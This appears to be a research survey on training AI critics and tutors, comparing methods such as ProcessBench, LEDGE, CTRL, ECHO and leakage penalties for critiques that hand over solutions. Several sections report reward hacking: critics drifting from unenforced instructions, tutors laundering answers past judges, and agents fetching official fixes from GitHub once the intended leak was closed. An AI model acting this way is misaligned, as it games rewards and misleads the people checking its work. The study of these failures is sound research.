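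With full feedback, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with MulFeRL improved by 15.3 points on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, but by only 1.1 on MATH-500. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's fix steps supply theorems that the smaller model hasn't learned, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

Altered critiques also differ from anything the reviser would normally see. A gap where a number used to be may confuse it, and a fully corrupted diagnosis can mislead it, so the loss in performance includes harm from bad advice as well as the missing help from good advice. Removing part of a critique is usually easier to interpret than replacing it with something false. Masking only the final answer removes too little, because it leaves a dictated fix intact.

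### Checking the located error against labels

None of the tests so far checks whether the critic found the right error. Checking this requires attempts in which someone has marked the first wrong step. ProcessBench provides these for mathematics. It divides each solution into numbered paragraphs, and the critic has to give the number of the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the critic's success rates on solutions with an error and on solutions without one, so a critic can't do well by finding fault with everything.

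RefCritic's critics write prose and not paragraph numbers. Tang and colleagues therefore passed each critique, along with the solution, to a second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which reported the paragraph that the critic had judged wrong. They didn't give this model the problem, which made it harder for the model to find the error by itself.

They trained two critics, one from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the other from R1-Qwen-14B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The table compares the trained critics' scores with those of the original models, prompted to act as critics. The rows are the four sources of ProcessBench's problems, roughly from school mathematics to olympiads.

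| Source of problems | Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | Trained | R1-Qwen-14B, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.7 | 81.9 | 75.9 | 86.3 |
| MATH | 52.6 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.1 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 72.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 41.3 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Average | 49.7 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 77.1 |

Both critics became clearly better at locating errors, although nobody had given them step labels in training. This is some of the best evidence that a critic can earn a solver-success reward and still learn to diagnose. But the solver-success reward was only one part of the training. The full reward was

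R = R_j + λ · R_r,

where R_j is 1 if the critic's verdict on the attempt is correct and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of eight revisions that are correct, and the critic gets it only when the attempt was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. Tang and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps of reinforcement learning, so the reward depended only on verdicts, and to 1 for the last 300.

The only reported ProcessBench scores are for the finished critics, so it's unclear which part of the reward produced the improvement. The verdict reward may well have produced most of it, since finding an error is one way to know that a solution is wrong, though not the only one.

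An ablation on the reviser's accuracy fits this reading. On OlympiadBench, the Qwen model scored 45.8% before any critique. It reached 53.6% with a critic trained for all 900 steps on verdicts, and 55.7% with the solver-success reward in the last 300 steps. The solver-success reward added 2.1 of the 9.9 points gained. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it added 1.3 and 1.6 points.

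ProcessBench measures whether a critic can locate errors. It doesn't show whether the reviser benefits from the location or from a supplied solution, because a critic that identifies the wrong step and then writes out the solution gets full marks. A rewrite with no diagnosis might also score well, since a second model could compare it with the attempt and report the first paragraph where they differ. The labels are also expensive, and few exist outside mathematics.

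### Scoring the critic and the editor separately

If the labels identify what is wrong with each attempt, a developer can write a correct critique for every failure. The reviser's success with these critiques shows how well it can do when the feedback is right. If it does worse with the real critic, the difference is due to the critic.

LEDGE follows this design for images. GenEval stores what each prompt requires, and its detector gives a reason for each failure, such as "expected handbag≥4, found 2". Agarwal and colleagues wrote a program that turns each reason into an editing instruction, which they call an oracle instruction. Here it would be to add two more handbags so that there are exactly four. The structured version of the critic fills in the same sentence templates, so its instructions differ from the oracle's only in their diagnoses. The images and the editor stay the same.

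The instruction gap is the benchmark score with oracle instructions minus the score with the critic's instructions. The editor gap is the share of failures that remain even with oracle instructions. On the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, the GenEval score was 42.2% without correction, 50.9% with the untrained critic and 64.3% with the oracle, so the instruction gap was 13.4 points. The editor gap was 61%, because the oracle repaired 512 of the 1,324 failures. With a second editor, the gaps were 13.3 points and 61%. On images from the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the editor gap was 68%.

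Agarwal and colleagues then trained the critic to reproduce oracle labels on separate prompts. It gave exactly the oracle's set of edits for 70.8% of the failures, up from 33.3% before training. The GenEval score rose to 59.4%, closing 63% of the instruction gap.

LEDGE measures d and f from the earlier formula separately. With d at 0.708 and f at 512/1,324, or about 0.39, the trained critic should repair d × f, or 27%, of the failures. It repaired 32%. Partly correct instructions and lucky edits probably explain the difference. The oracle failed to repair 7% of the images that the trained critic repaired, 25% of those the untrained critic repaired and 33% of those the generic instruction repaired, which suggests that luck mattered more for the weaker instructions.

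LEDGE also includes a check that a ProcessBench-style test should copy. GenEval's prompts follow fixed templates, so a critic could guess the error without looking at the image. Agarwal and colleagues wrote a rule that always gives the most common error for each type of prompt. It matched the oracle on 49.1% of the failures, compared with 33.3% for the untrained critic. The rule can never approve an image, though, and over all 2,212 images it was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the trained critic. It still beat the trained critic on failures involving counts and colours.

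The labels can be wrong. The detector that supplied the training labels also did the scoring, so a critic may learn the detector's mistakes. A human annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image confirmed 60% of a sample of the trained critic's repairs and 80% of a sample of the untrained critic's. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the trained critic's advantage at 3.4 points, compared with 9.0 on GenEval. Each sample contained 40 repairs, so this estimate is also rough.

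LEDGE can separate a wrong instruction from a badly executed one, but it can't detect when a critic hands over the solution. An instruction to add two handbags dictates the fix, and the editor needs this because it can't work out the repair from a description of the fault. To use the same design for text, a developer would have to write oracle critiques that locate and explain the error without prescribing the repair. This is harder than filling in templates, and in mathematics a checker that only compares final answers can't provide that location or explanation.

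### When the critic writes the correction

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, score a critique by the correction that follows it, because they consider verdicts a poor guide to its quality. They asked graduate students to judge critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written for CriticBench, a benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but the students rated nearly a third of those critiques as low quality, for instance because the critic had correctly rejected a solution without finding the true error.

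In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the correction in a single reply. The prompt instructs the model to check the solution step by step, give the number of the first wrong step, and then continue from that point to a correct answer. Because the benchmark scores only the correction's final answer, a model can solve the problem itself, add a plausible critique and receive full marks.

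Tang and colleagues recognise this shortcut, so they adjusted the prompt to discourage it and had another model look for replies that solved the problem first, or that pointed out an error and then avoided it. People reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required procedure, so the researchers left the check out of the benchmark. This is reassuring about models that were not trained on the score. But the check covers only the order and content of the text, so a model that worked out the answer first and then presented it as a correction would pass. Training a critic to maximise the score would give it an incentive to do this.

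The benchmark's results suggest that critics would benefit from the shortcut. The table gives the models' average accuracy on eight question sets when they answered unaided, when they corrected solutions of which about half were already right, and when they corrected only wrong solutions.

| Model | Unaided | Half the solutions right | All solutions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 55.8 | 41.5 |
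| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 58.7 | 37.5 |

All three models scored 14 to 30 points lower when given a wrong solution than when working on their own, so they would probably have done better to ignore it and answer afresh. By contrast, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 59.3% unaided and 65.6% on the mixed set, but we can't tell from the score whether it found the errors or just benefited from seeing another model's answer next to its own. RealCritic is a reasonable measure of how well a model can improve a given solution, but it doesn't show whether the model diagnosed the errors or solved the problem again.

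### Splitting a 20-point gain

The tests are most informative in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver gets 40 of 100 problems right, a critic raises this to 60, and the reviser never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. A developer cuts each critique into parts and gives the same reviser a little more of it each time.

| What the reviser receives | Problems right | Added | Source of the gain |
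|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the first attempt stands | 40 | | |
| Verdict only | 45 | 5 | Verdict, including luck on a second try |
| Verdict, location of the error and reason | 51 | 6 | Diagnosis |
| The same, plus suggested fixes and worked steps, with the final answer masked | 56 | 5 | Handover by dictated fix or rewrite |
| The whole critique | 60 | 4 | Handover by answer leak |

The verdict accounts for 5 of the 20 points, the diagnosis for 6 and handovers for 9. The other tests can check this split and help estimate how much better diagnoses would add. If the critic alone solves 20 of the 60 failed problems, it had enough correct solutions to account for the 9 repairs from handovers. If labels show that it located the error in 40 of the 60, its diagnoses added one repair for every six or seven errors located. At that rate, a correct diagnosis for all 60 would add 9 points instead of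 6, so better diagnoses could raise the total by only about 3 points unless the reviser also became better at using them.

The split also depends on the order in which the developer adds the parts. The reviser can solve some problems with either a diagnosis or a fix, and the table credits those to whichever was added first. If the reviser got 58 right with the verdict, fixes and answer but no diagnosis, adding the diagnosis last would credit 13 points to handovers and 2 to diagnosis. Running both orders gives a range for each, here 2 to 6 points for diagnosis and 9 to 13 for handovers.

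## Limits on what the critic may see and write

A developer can try to prevent handovers without changing the reward. They can restrict what the critic writes, edit the critique before the reviser reads it, or withhold the information the critic would need to hand over a solution.

### Instructions in the prompt

CTRL prompts the critic to analyse an answer and give constructive feedback, with the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions." The prompt doesn't define a direct solution. A complete program clearly counts as one, but a numbered list of steps for a different algorithm may not. The instruction therefore rules out rewrites more clearly than it rules out dictated fixes.

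The reward also doesn't depend on whether the critic follows the instruction not to hand over solutions. The critic follows it at first because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. If 2% of its critiques hand over a solution anyway, a group of eight contains at least one handover about 15% of the time. CTRL's two passes through its training data make about 150,000 groups, so more than 22,000 would contain a handover. Whenever a handover succeeds and some other critiques in its group fail, the update makes handovers more likely. The only thing that counteracts this is the small penalty for drifting from the reference version of the model, which still obeys the prompt.

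Instructing a critic not to give away the solution is safer when the critic isn't being trained. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a feedback provider writes critiques and only the model that reads them is trained, so the provider gets no reward for breaking its instructions. Leaked solutions would still do harm, as they do with hints, because one of the two training methods teaches the model to produce its revised answer without seeing the feedback.

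### A stricter instruction, and how critiques drifted from it

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, put much tighter limits in the prompt. Their system, ECHO, trains an agent and its critic together on tasks such as buying a described product on a simulated shopping site (WebShop) or running a simulated science experiment (SciWorld). The critic reads the task, the agent's steps and the official score, then writes a critique, and the agent tries again. The critic may give at most one or two brief, high-level suggestions. It may not refer to specific text in the agent's replies and may describe only how the agent should change its general behaviour or strategy. If the attempt got full marks, the critic writes "none".

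These rules block rewrites and probably most answer leaks. They also block much of what makes a diagnosis useful, because the critic can't refer to a specific step, as in "step 3 is wrong". In the two-pump problem, a critic that followed them could write "You should check how quantities combine before you average them", which is closer to dictating a mild fix than to diagnosing the error. A step number would be of limited use to ECHO's agent anyway, because the agent sees only the task and the critique when it makes its second attempt, not its first attempt.

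ECHO's critic gets more reward for larger gains in the agent's score, and gains near full marks count extra. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns over five times as much reward as a rise from 0.10 to 0.15. The reward formula has no term for the rules in the prompt. Li and colleagues had an external model sort critiques from different phases of training by specificity. Coarse critiques give general guidance, and fine-grained ones identify precise errors or decision points. The table omits a middle category.

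| Share of critiques | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, coarse | 62% | 35% | 9% |
| WebShop, fine-grained | 13% | 23% | 42% |
| SciWorld, coarse | 69% | 39% | 12% |
| SciWorld, fine-grained | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The critic was prompted to give high-level suggestions throughout training, yet by the end few of its critiques were coarse. Li and colleagues explain that the agent's mistakes became subtler and the critic adapted to them. That is plausible, but the critic may also have stopped following an instruction that the reward didn't enforce. The change may have been useful, since a precise critique is more likely to locate an error. When Li and colleagues kept the critic's weights fixed, the final score of an agent based on Qwen3-4B fell from 90.0 to 83.6 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 68.6 on SciWorld. However, their categories don't separate critiques that identify a precise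 error from those that dictate a precise action, so the critic could have moved towards diagnosis, dictated fixes or both.

Neither CTRL nor ECHO includes a run that trains the same critic without its limits, so their results don't show how much the limits changed what the critics learned or lowered accuracy.

### Length limits

Xie and colleagues capped critiques at 768 tokens during reinforcement learning and 1,024 when they used the critic afterwards. They list the cap among their training settings and don't present it as a way to stop the critic from handing over solutions. It would be a weak safeguard, because many competition programs in Python are shorter than 768 tokens, which is somewhat under 600 English words. The solver's program for the circular-array problem, at about thirty lines, is one example.

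The weakness of a much lower cap is different. It can block a diagnosis while allowing a shorter critique that gives away the solution. Of the four critiques of the two-pump problem, the answer leak is 10 words long, the dictated fix 11, the rewrite about 26 and the diagnosis 28. A 15-word cap would allow the answer leak and the dictated fix but block the diagnosis, and no cap would block the rewrite without also blocking the diagnosis.

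A word limit on critiques is more useful when solutions are long. A complete proof might take two pages and an explanation of one faulty step might take a paragraph, so a 200-word limit would rule out the full proof but leave room for the diagnosis. The critic could still state the final answer or name the method to use, and if the reward favours handing over solutions, training under a limit should push it towards doing so.

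A length cap can also cut off a critique's verdict, which CTRL's format puts at the end.

### Required fields

CTRL's critic has to write an analysis, a list of improvement suggestions and an overall judgement of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The judgement determines when the system stops revising. Xie and colleagues wanted critiques that judge a program and also help to improve it.

The suggestions field encourages the critic to dictate fixes, because the critic has to fill it with something the reviser can act on. The examples from the supervised stage may strengthen this tendency, since the hint for a program that failed every test was to start over. When a critic tells the reviser to start over, the obvious suggestion to add is a plan for the new program. The analysis field doesn't counter this, since the critic can fill it with a general remark about the program's weaknesses without locating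 an error.

A format designed for diagnosis would ask for the first wrong step and why it is wrong, and have no field for suggestions. Choi and colleagues tested something similar with GPT-5-mini, which they did not train. They compared their usual critiques, which identify the error and suggest a fix, with critiques that identify the error without saying how to correct it. The table gives the solver's accuracy in per cent when it received each critique as an ordinary message and rewrote its answer.

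| Solver and benchmark | Before feedback | Nine rounds, error and fix | Nine rounds, error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3 | 46.0 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GPQA | 5.6 | 27.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, hard MATH problems | 49.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |

When the critique gave no fix, about half of the gain remained in mathematics, but only a sixth to a quarter on the science questions of GPQA. This may be because a small model can often redo a calculation when told that a step is wrong, but can't recall a fact it never learned. A developer who wants correct answers from weak revisers would therefore lose much of the gain by banning suggestions. A ban would also leave a trained critic with a strong incentive to put the fix elsewhere, such as in the analysis.

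### Editing the critique before the reviser reads it

A developer can remove leaks from the finished critique instead of relying on the critic to follow instructions. Choi and colleagues did this with a four-step procedure, defining an answer leak as any explicit revelation of the correct answer. They applied it in two settings. In the ordinary one, the solver receives the critique as a message. In the other, which they call in-place feedback, a second agent corrects the solver's text directly and the solver continues from there.

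1. GPT-5-mini reads the attempt and the correct answer and writes a critique, under instructions not to reveal the answer.
2. A scan looks for any passage in the critique that reveals the correct answer and masks it.
3. For in-place feedback, a second agent (also GPT-5-mini) finds the sentence that the critique refers to, replaces it with a corrected one and deletes later text that may depend on the mistake.
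4. A further scan deletes any part of the agent's output that exposes the solution, and the solver continues from what remains.

This procedure is better than an instruction alone because it catches cases where the critic doesn't follow it. In the two-pump problem, it would turn the answer leak into "The tank fills in ___", which gives the reviser nothing beyond the verdict. It would do much less to the rewrite, removing the result but leaving "Together they deliver 120" and the division that follows. The dictated fix would pass unchanged because it never states the answer. A scan for explicit answers could also miss "120 minutes" or "The tank fills in half the time you found".

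The results without fixes suggest that the solver's accuracy on GPQA depended mainly on the critique's suggested fixes, which the masks leave in place. That suited the experiment, because Choi and colleagues wanted to imitate an expert who corrects mistakes. But a developer who used the same masks to force a critic to diagnose would mostly fail.

With in-place feedback, the second agent writes the corrected step itself instead of only suggesting a change. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, found that the agent rewrote valid text unnecessarily in only 1.6% of its edits on the mathematics problems. The agent more often applied only part of the feedback (33.4%) or deleted too much (18.2%).

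Choi and colleagues instead chose to supply correct values on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. A program compares the solver's grid with the puzzle's constraints and reports up to four errors per round, in the form "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Nine rounds of four corrections could fill a 36-cell grid, the largest in the set. Improvement on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a solver can reason from a diagnosis.

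If a developer applied masks while training a critic, the masks would affect the reward indirectly. A masked answer can't help the reviser, so a critique with a plain answer leak would earn only what the rest of the critique earned. But a leak that got past the scan would still earn the full reward, and training would make such leaks more common. The developer would have to update the masks as the critic changed, which wasn't an issue for Choi and colleagues because GPT-5-mini's weights never changed.

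CTRL used a simpler filter that removed supervised-stage examples that mentioned the hint. Xie and colleagues say they did this to prevent hallucination, because a critic that learned from such examples might refer to hints it had never received. The filter checked for references to the hint, not for the information in it, so a critique could state the expected output of a failing test and stay in the training set as long as it didn't mention where the value came from.

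### Withholding the answer

The most reliable way to stop a critic from copying a reference solution is not to show it one. But information that helps the critic hand over a solution can also help it find the error.

| What the critic also sees | What it can give away | How it helps with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the attempt is correct | The verdict | Prevents false alarms |
| A failing test | One expected output | Gives a concrete case to trace through the program |
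| The final answer | The final answer | Reveals that an error exists, but not where |
| A reference solution | The whole solution | Allows a comparison step by step |

Test results are a good compromise in programming, because a failing test shows that something is wrong without revealing the algorithm that would fix it. Xie and colleagues measured the benefit on CodeContests before and after training. The second and third columns of numbers are shares of all programs.

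| What the reviser worked with | Pass rate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (first attempt) | 7.88% | | |
| Raw test results, no critique | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique from untrained critic without test results | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critique from untrained critic with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critique from critic after supervised stage, no test results | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
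| Critique from critic after both stages, no test results | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Adding test results raised the pass rate with the untrained critic by 3.4 points. Of this gain, 1.82 points came from no longer breaking correct programs. A critic could get much of that benefit from the pass/fail verdict alone, which carries no information about the solution. The other 1.58 points came from extra repairs, where details of the failure probably helped.

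CTRL's critic sees test results only while it writes examples for the supervised stage, so it can learn from them but can't leak them later. The final critic matched the pass rate of the untrained critic that could see the tests. The supervised stage alone was less successful. It made the critic's verdicts more accurate, but the critiques also broke more correct programs. Perhaps the critic had learned to assert specific faults as if it could still see test results.

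Withholding the reference lowers q, the chance that the critic can supply a correct solution, only to the critic's unaided success rate. So a critic much stronger than its solver can still hand over solutions.

### A verifier that doesn't know the outcome

In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) enforce the separation by restricting what a verifier can see, instead of asking a model to keep information secret. They evaluate AI systems on long research tasks, such as designing the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. An outcome verifier scores the final submission against hidden data. A process verifier reads the record of what the system did and judges, for example, whether it used its tools properly, considered alternatives and supported its claims with evidence. The process verifier can't see the verified outcome, the system's private reasoning or the system's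 identity.

The process verifier's findings can go back to the system as a repair note for a new attempt. The note gives feedback on each faulty step and describes what better conduct would have looked like wherever the system scored below the top band. It omits the outcome, the correct answer and the outcome score. The process verifier never had the answer, so nobody has to trust it to keep the answer out of the note. The only exception to the separation between process verification and the outcome is an integrity check that consults the outcome to detect fabrication.

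Like CTRL's critic, a blind verifier can still work out a better approach and dictate it. Its main weakness is that it may approve a careful, well-supported argument whose conclusion is wrong. A critic that knows only that the answer is wrong would have a reason to look harder. Wang and colleagues value the process score partly because the true outcome of a research task can take months or years to arrive, and until then there is no answer to withhold from the verifier.

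### Leaks that nobody intended

A developer who withholds the reference also has to keep it from leaking. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents in 147 environments, which set tasks and return feedback on the agents' work. The environments involve no trained critic, but their feedback plays a similar role, and 60 of them returned some form of the reference to the model. The reference usually leaked through feedback text, tool results that carried extra data into the agent's context, or error messages meant to help an agent retry.

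SWE-rebench V2, a collection of software repair tasks, returned a list of the hidden tests after every failed submission, showing each test's name and whether it had passed. Test names often describe the behaviour a program should have, so the list can partly dictate the fix. Zarov and colleagues cut this feedback to correctness, scores and counts. They also keep reference answers on a server the agents can't reach, and add hidden tests to the agents' workspace only during grading.

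Closing one route often led the agents to another. In OpenSWE, another set of repair tasks, the agents could at first find the official fix in the code's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. A critic under similar pressure might find a similar workaround, such as moving a forbidden rewrite into its list of suggestions.

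Feedback limited to correctness, scores and counts is hard to exploit, but it contains no diagnosis. A software agent can make up for this by running the code and looking for the fault itself. A reviser that can only reread its own attempt would lose most of the help, as the MulFeRL models did when a bare verdict gave them only about a fifth of the gain.

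## Penalties and gates for leaked solutions

A developer can make the reward depend on the critique, whereas prompts, length caps and masks leave the reward unchanged. This requires a leakage judge, a rule or model that decides whether the critique gives away the solution. If the judge finds a leak, the developer can either subtract a penalty from the critic's reward or replace that reward with a fixed negative one. Replacement works as a gate because the critic is rewarded for the reviser's success only if its critique passes the judge.

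The rewards in CTRL, Critique-RL and RefCritic contain no such term, so the experiments below come from tutors.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that a handover earns 0.95 on average, as it did for the invented critic that saw the reference solution, and that a diagnosis earns 0.35. The judge catches 60% of handovers and wrongly flags 10% of diagnoses. If the developer subtracts a penalty λ from every flagged critique, the average rewards become

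handover: 0.95 − 0.6λ

diagnosis: 0.35 − 0.1λ

Without a penalty, handing over the solution earns the critic 0.60 more than diagnosing the error, and each unit of the penalty λ reduces that difference by 0.5. Diagnosis therefore earns more only if λ is greater than 1.2, which is more than the critic gets for a successful revision.

If a flagged critique receives −λ and nothing else, the averages are

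handover: 0.4 × 0.95 − 0.6λ = 0.38 − 0.6λ

diagnosis: 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1λ = 0.315 − 0.1λ

The gap is now only 0.065, so a penalty of 0.13 is enough. Most of the deterrent comes from cancelling the 0.95 that a caught handover would have earned.

Let H and D be the average rewards for a handover and a diagnosis, and let a and b be the shares of each that the judge flags. Diagnosis earns more when

subtracted penalty: λ > (H − D) / (a − b)

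replaced reward: λ > [(1 − a)H − (1 − b)D] / (a − b)

Both thresholds depend heavily on the judge's catch rate, a. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Handovers the judge catches | Subtracted penalty needed | Penalty needed if it replaces the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | none; a reward of zero is enough |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough |

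The two designs also behave differently within a GRPO group. If the judge flags all eight critiques, subtracting the same penalty from each lowers the group's mean equally, so the advantages don't change and the critic keeps learning which handover works best. If the penalty replaces the reward, all eight critiques get the same reward and the critic learns nothing from the group. Neither design pushes the critic away from handovers unless some critiques in the group pass the judge, so it's best to apply the penalty from the start, before handovers become common.

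### A tutor trained at six penalty weights

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried both designs. Their tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved about 66% of the mathematics problems alone. Their student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved about 25%. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, voted four times on each conversation. Two votes concerned leaked answers and two concerned helpfulness, which covered faults such as overlong messages and a tutor that does most of the talking. A single rejection triggered the penalty:

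reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if any vote rejects, otherwise 0).

In the version they call "hard", a rejected conversation simply gets −λ.

They tested each tutor on 500 new problems and used a different model, Gemma3-27B, to detect leaks. The gain in the table is the rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points. The teaching score comes from a separate model that rates how well a tutor's replies teach, and it played no part in training.

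| Tutor | Gain in solve rate | Conversations with a leaked solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Penalty replaces the reward, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
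| No reward for the solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leak rate, even though the prompt told the tutor never to reveal the answer. A penalty weight of 0.5 brought the rate below the untrained tutor's. The threshold was probably much lower than 1.2 because a leak was worth less here than in the invented example. Adding the gains to the student's starting rate of about 25% gives a solve rate of about 61% with the tutor that leaked freely and 46% with the tutor that rarely leaked. If the true gap between leaking and guiding was about 0.15, and the judge's catch rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.3.

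Above 0.5, the leak rate went down, up and down again. With 500 conversations per tutor, chance in the test set explains a difference of only two or three points, so most of this variation probably comes from the training runs. The general trend is clear, but a developer can't tell from these results whether 0.75 is better than 1.25.

As the arithmetic would suggest, replacing the reward at λ = 1.0 cut leaks to 5.3%, compared with 18.4% for subtraction at the same weight. It also halved the student's gain, to barely above the gain with the untrained tutor. A version of this tutor that could reason privately before each reply raised the gain to 20.5 points and leaked in 6.9% of conversations. The tutor trained without any reward for the solve rate leaked least but helped the student less than the untrained tutor did, so a judge's penalty for leaks is not enough without a reward for the student's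 success.

These gains aren't good evidence of learning, because the student answers the problem it has just discussed while the conversation is still visible. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning would require a later test of whether the student can apply the topic elsewhere. They also ran some of the tutors on MathTutorBench, a separate benchmark of tutoring skills. On one of its tests of how well replies guide students, the tutor's replies beat a human teacher's 39% of the time at λ = 0, 48% at 0.75 and 57% at 1.25.

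But the penalty didn't improve the tutor's ability to find mistakes. On the benchmark's mistake-location task, the tutors scored 0.36, 0.36 and 0.35 at the same three weights, while the untrained model scored 0.39. The penalty taught the tutor to withhold solutions, but nothing in the reward required it to locate the student's error.

### A gate with stricter rules

*The Assistance Dilemma* reduces the value of a leak before penalising it. After the conversation, the student attempts a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, so knowing the original answer is almost useless. The student can see its own messages from the conversation, but a placeholder replaces the tutor's.

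They also added two gates, one against handovers and one against factual errors. If a conversation fails either, the tutor's reward is −0.2, however well the student does. For the handover gate, a judge model (Qwen3.6-27B) reads the problem, the correct answer and the visible conversation. It has three grounds for rejection:

1. The tutor states the final answer, in any form, before the student has.
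2. The tutor names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has made any attempt.
3. The tutor lays out the complete solution path and leaves the student only arithmetic or restating.

The judge counts a leak even when the tutor phrases it as a question. For example, a tutor that asks "what do you get when you factor out x?" has told the student to factor out x. This rule closes a loophole that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had observed, in which tutors with low penalties passed on the solution in fragments such as "2+3=?". When the judge rejects a conversation, it must also quote the message that leaked the solution.

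The judge votes three times and the majority decides. If the votes were independent, a judge that caught 60% of handovers and wrongly flagged 10% of diagnoses would improve to 65% and 3%. But three votes from one model on the same text will often share the same mistake, so voting mostly removes random errors and does little about a type of leak the judge consistently misses.

The researchers trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor with parts of the method removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not the judge used in training, then counted how often each version handed over the solution.

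| Tutor | Conversations with a handover | Student's gain on the new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31% | 0.25 |
| Without the gates | 61% | 0.23 |
| Tested on the original problem, tutor's words hidden | 47% | 0.23 |

The gates halved the handover rate and barely affected the student's gain. Without them, a tutor that handed over the solution did about as well as one that didn't, so nothing in training discouraged handovers. A small penalty was enough because, when H and D earn equal rewards, subtracting any penalty above zero favours guidance, and replacing the reward does so with no penalty at all. The researchers could therefore use −0.2 for every model size without tuning it. This depends on the new test and doesn't extend to a critic whose reviser retries the same problem with the critique in view.

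Many handovers remained despite the gates. After training, the handover rate was 25% for a 9-billion-parameter tutor. The rate for a 14-billion-parameter tutor fell from 98% to 32%. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, had a rate of 9% both before and after training. The researchers trained each version in the table only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, though the gap between 31% and 61% is large.

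### Why the judge catches less over time

The threshold of 0.13 applies to the mixture of handovers that the critic writes at the start of training. Suppose that 60% of these are plain, and the judge catches 90% of them. The other 40% are disguised, for instance as a remark about method, and the judge catches 15%. Together, this gives the overall catch rate of 60%. With a replaced reward and a penalty of 0.2, the averages are

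plain handover: 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.09

disguised handover: 0.85 × 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.78

diagnosis: 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.30

The penalty is too small to deter disguised handovers, which earn more than twice as much as a diagnosis, even though the average handover earns less than a diagnosis, at 0.26. Because training acts on individual critiques, plain handovers disappear and disguised ones become more common, until the judge catches only 15% of handovers. At that point, the penalty would have to be about 10 to deter them, or 12 if the developer subtracts it.

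Disguising a handover may make it less useful to the reviser, which would slow this down. With these numbers, though, a disguised handover gets more reward than a diagnosis as long as it succeeds more than 38% of the time. A critic may also rarely or never write a good disguise, which would leave training little or nothing to reinforce.

*The Assistance Dilemma* reports signs of this in tutors. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which the paper calls "answer-echo laundering". Masking leaves the student's own messages in place, so the answer remains. Some tutors also filled turns with empty messages and got credit for gains that the student made unaided. The researchers looked for such behaviour by reading conversations and having a separate judge score how much of the work the student had done. Their second gate includes rules against asking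 a student to repeat the tutor's words and against making no attempt to teach.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter tutor on the scores of a reward model that rates each conversation on eight qualities, one of which is control of leaks. The tutor gets no separate reward for the student's success. On a scale where 100 is best, its leak-control score rose from 41.1 to 76.5 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, and from 63.8 to 89.3 when the reward model was. As a rough comparison, the reward model's shortfall from 100 was about 61% of Gemini's before training and 46% afterwards.

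This is the direction expected from the argument, but the evidence is weak. For GPT-5.1, which Chang and colleagues didn't train, the reward model detected only 31% of the shortfall. A fall may mean only that a better tutor leaks more subtly.

*PEARL* also shows that a leak score can fail to improve when it is averaged with other goals. When Chang and colleagues averaged the eight scores into one reward, most of the others rose but the leak score fell from 75.9 to 74.1. It rose to 84.7 when they computed a separate advantage for each quality before averaging, so that each counted equally. These scores come from their own reward model. A conversation that ended before the teaching was complete scored zero on everything, so the tutor could not earn a high leak score by stopping early.

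### Hints, dictated fixes and false rejections

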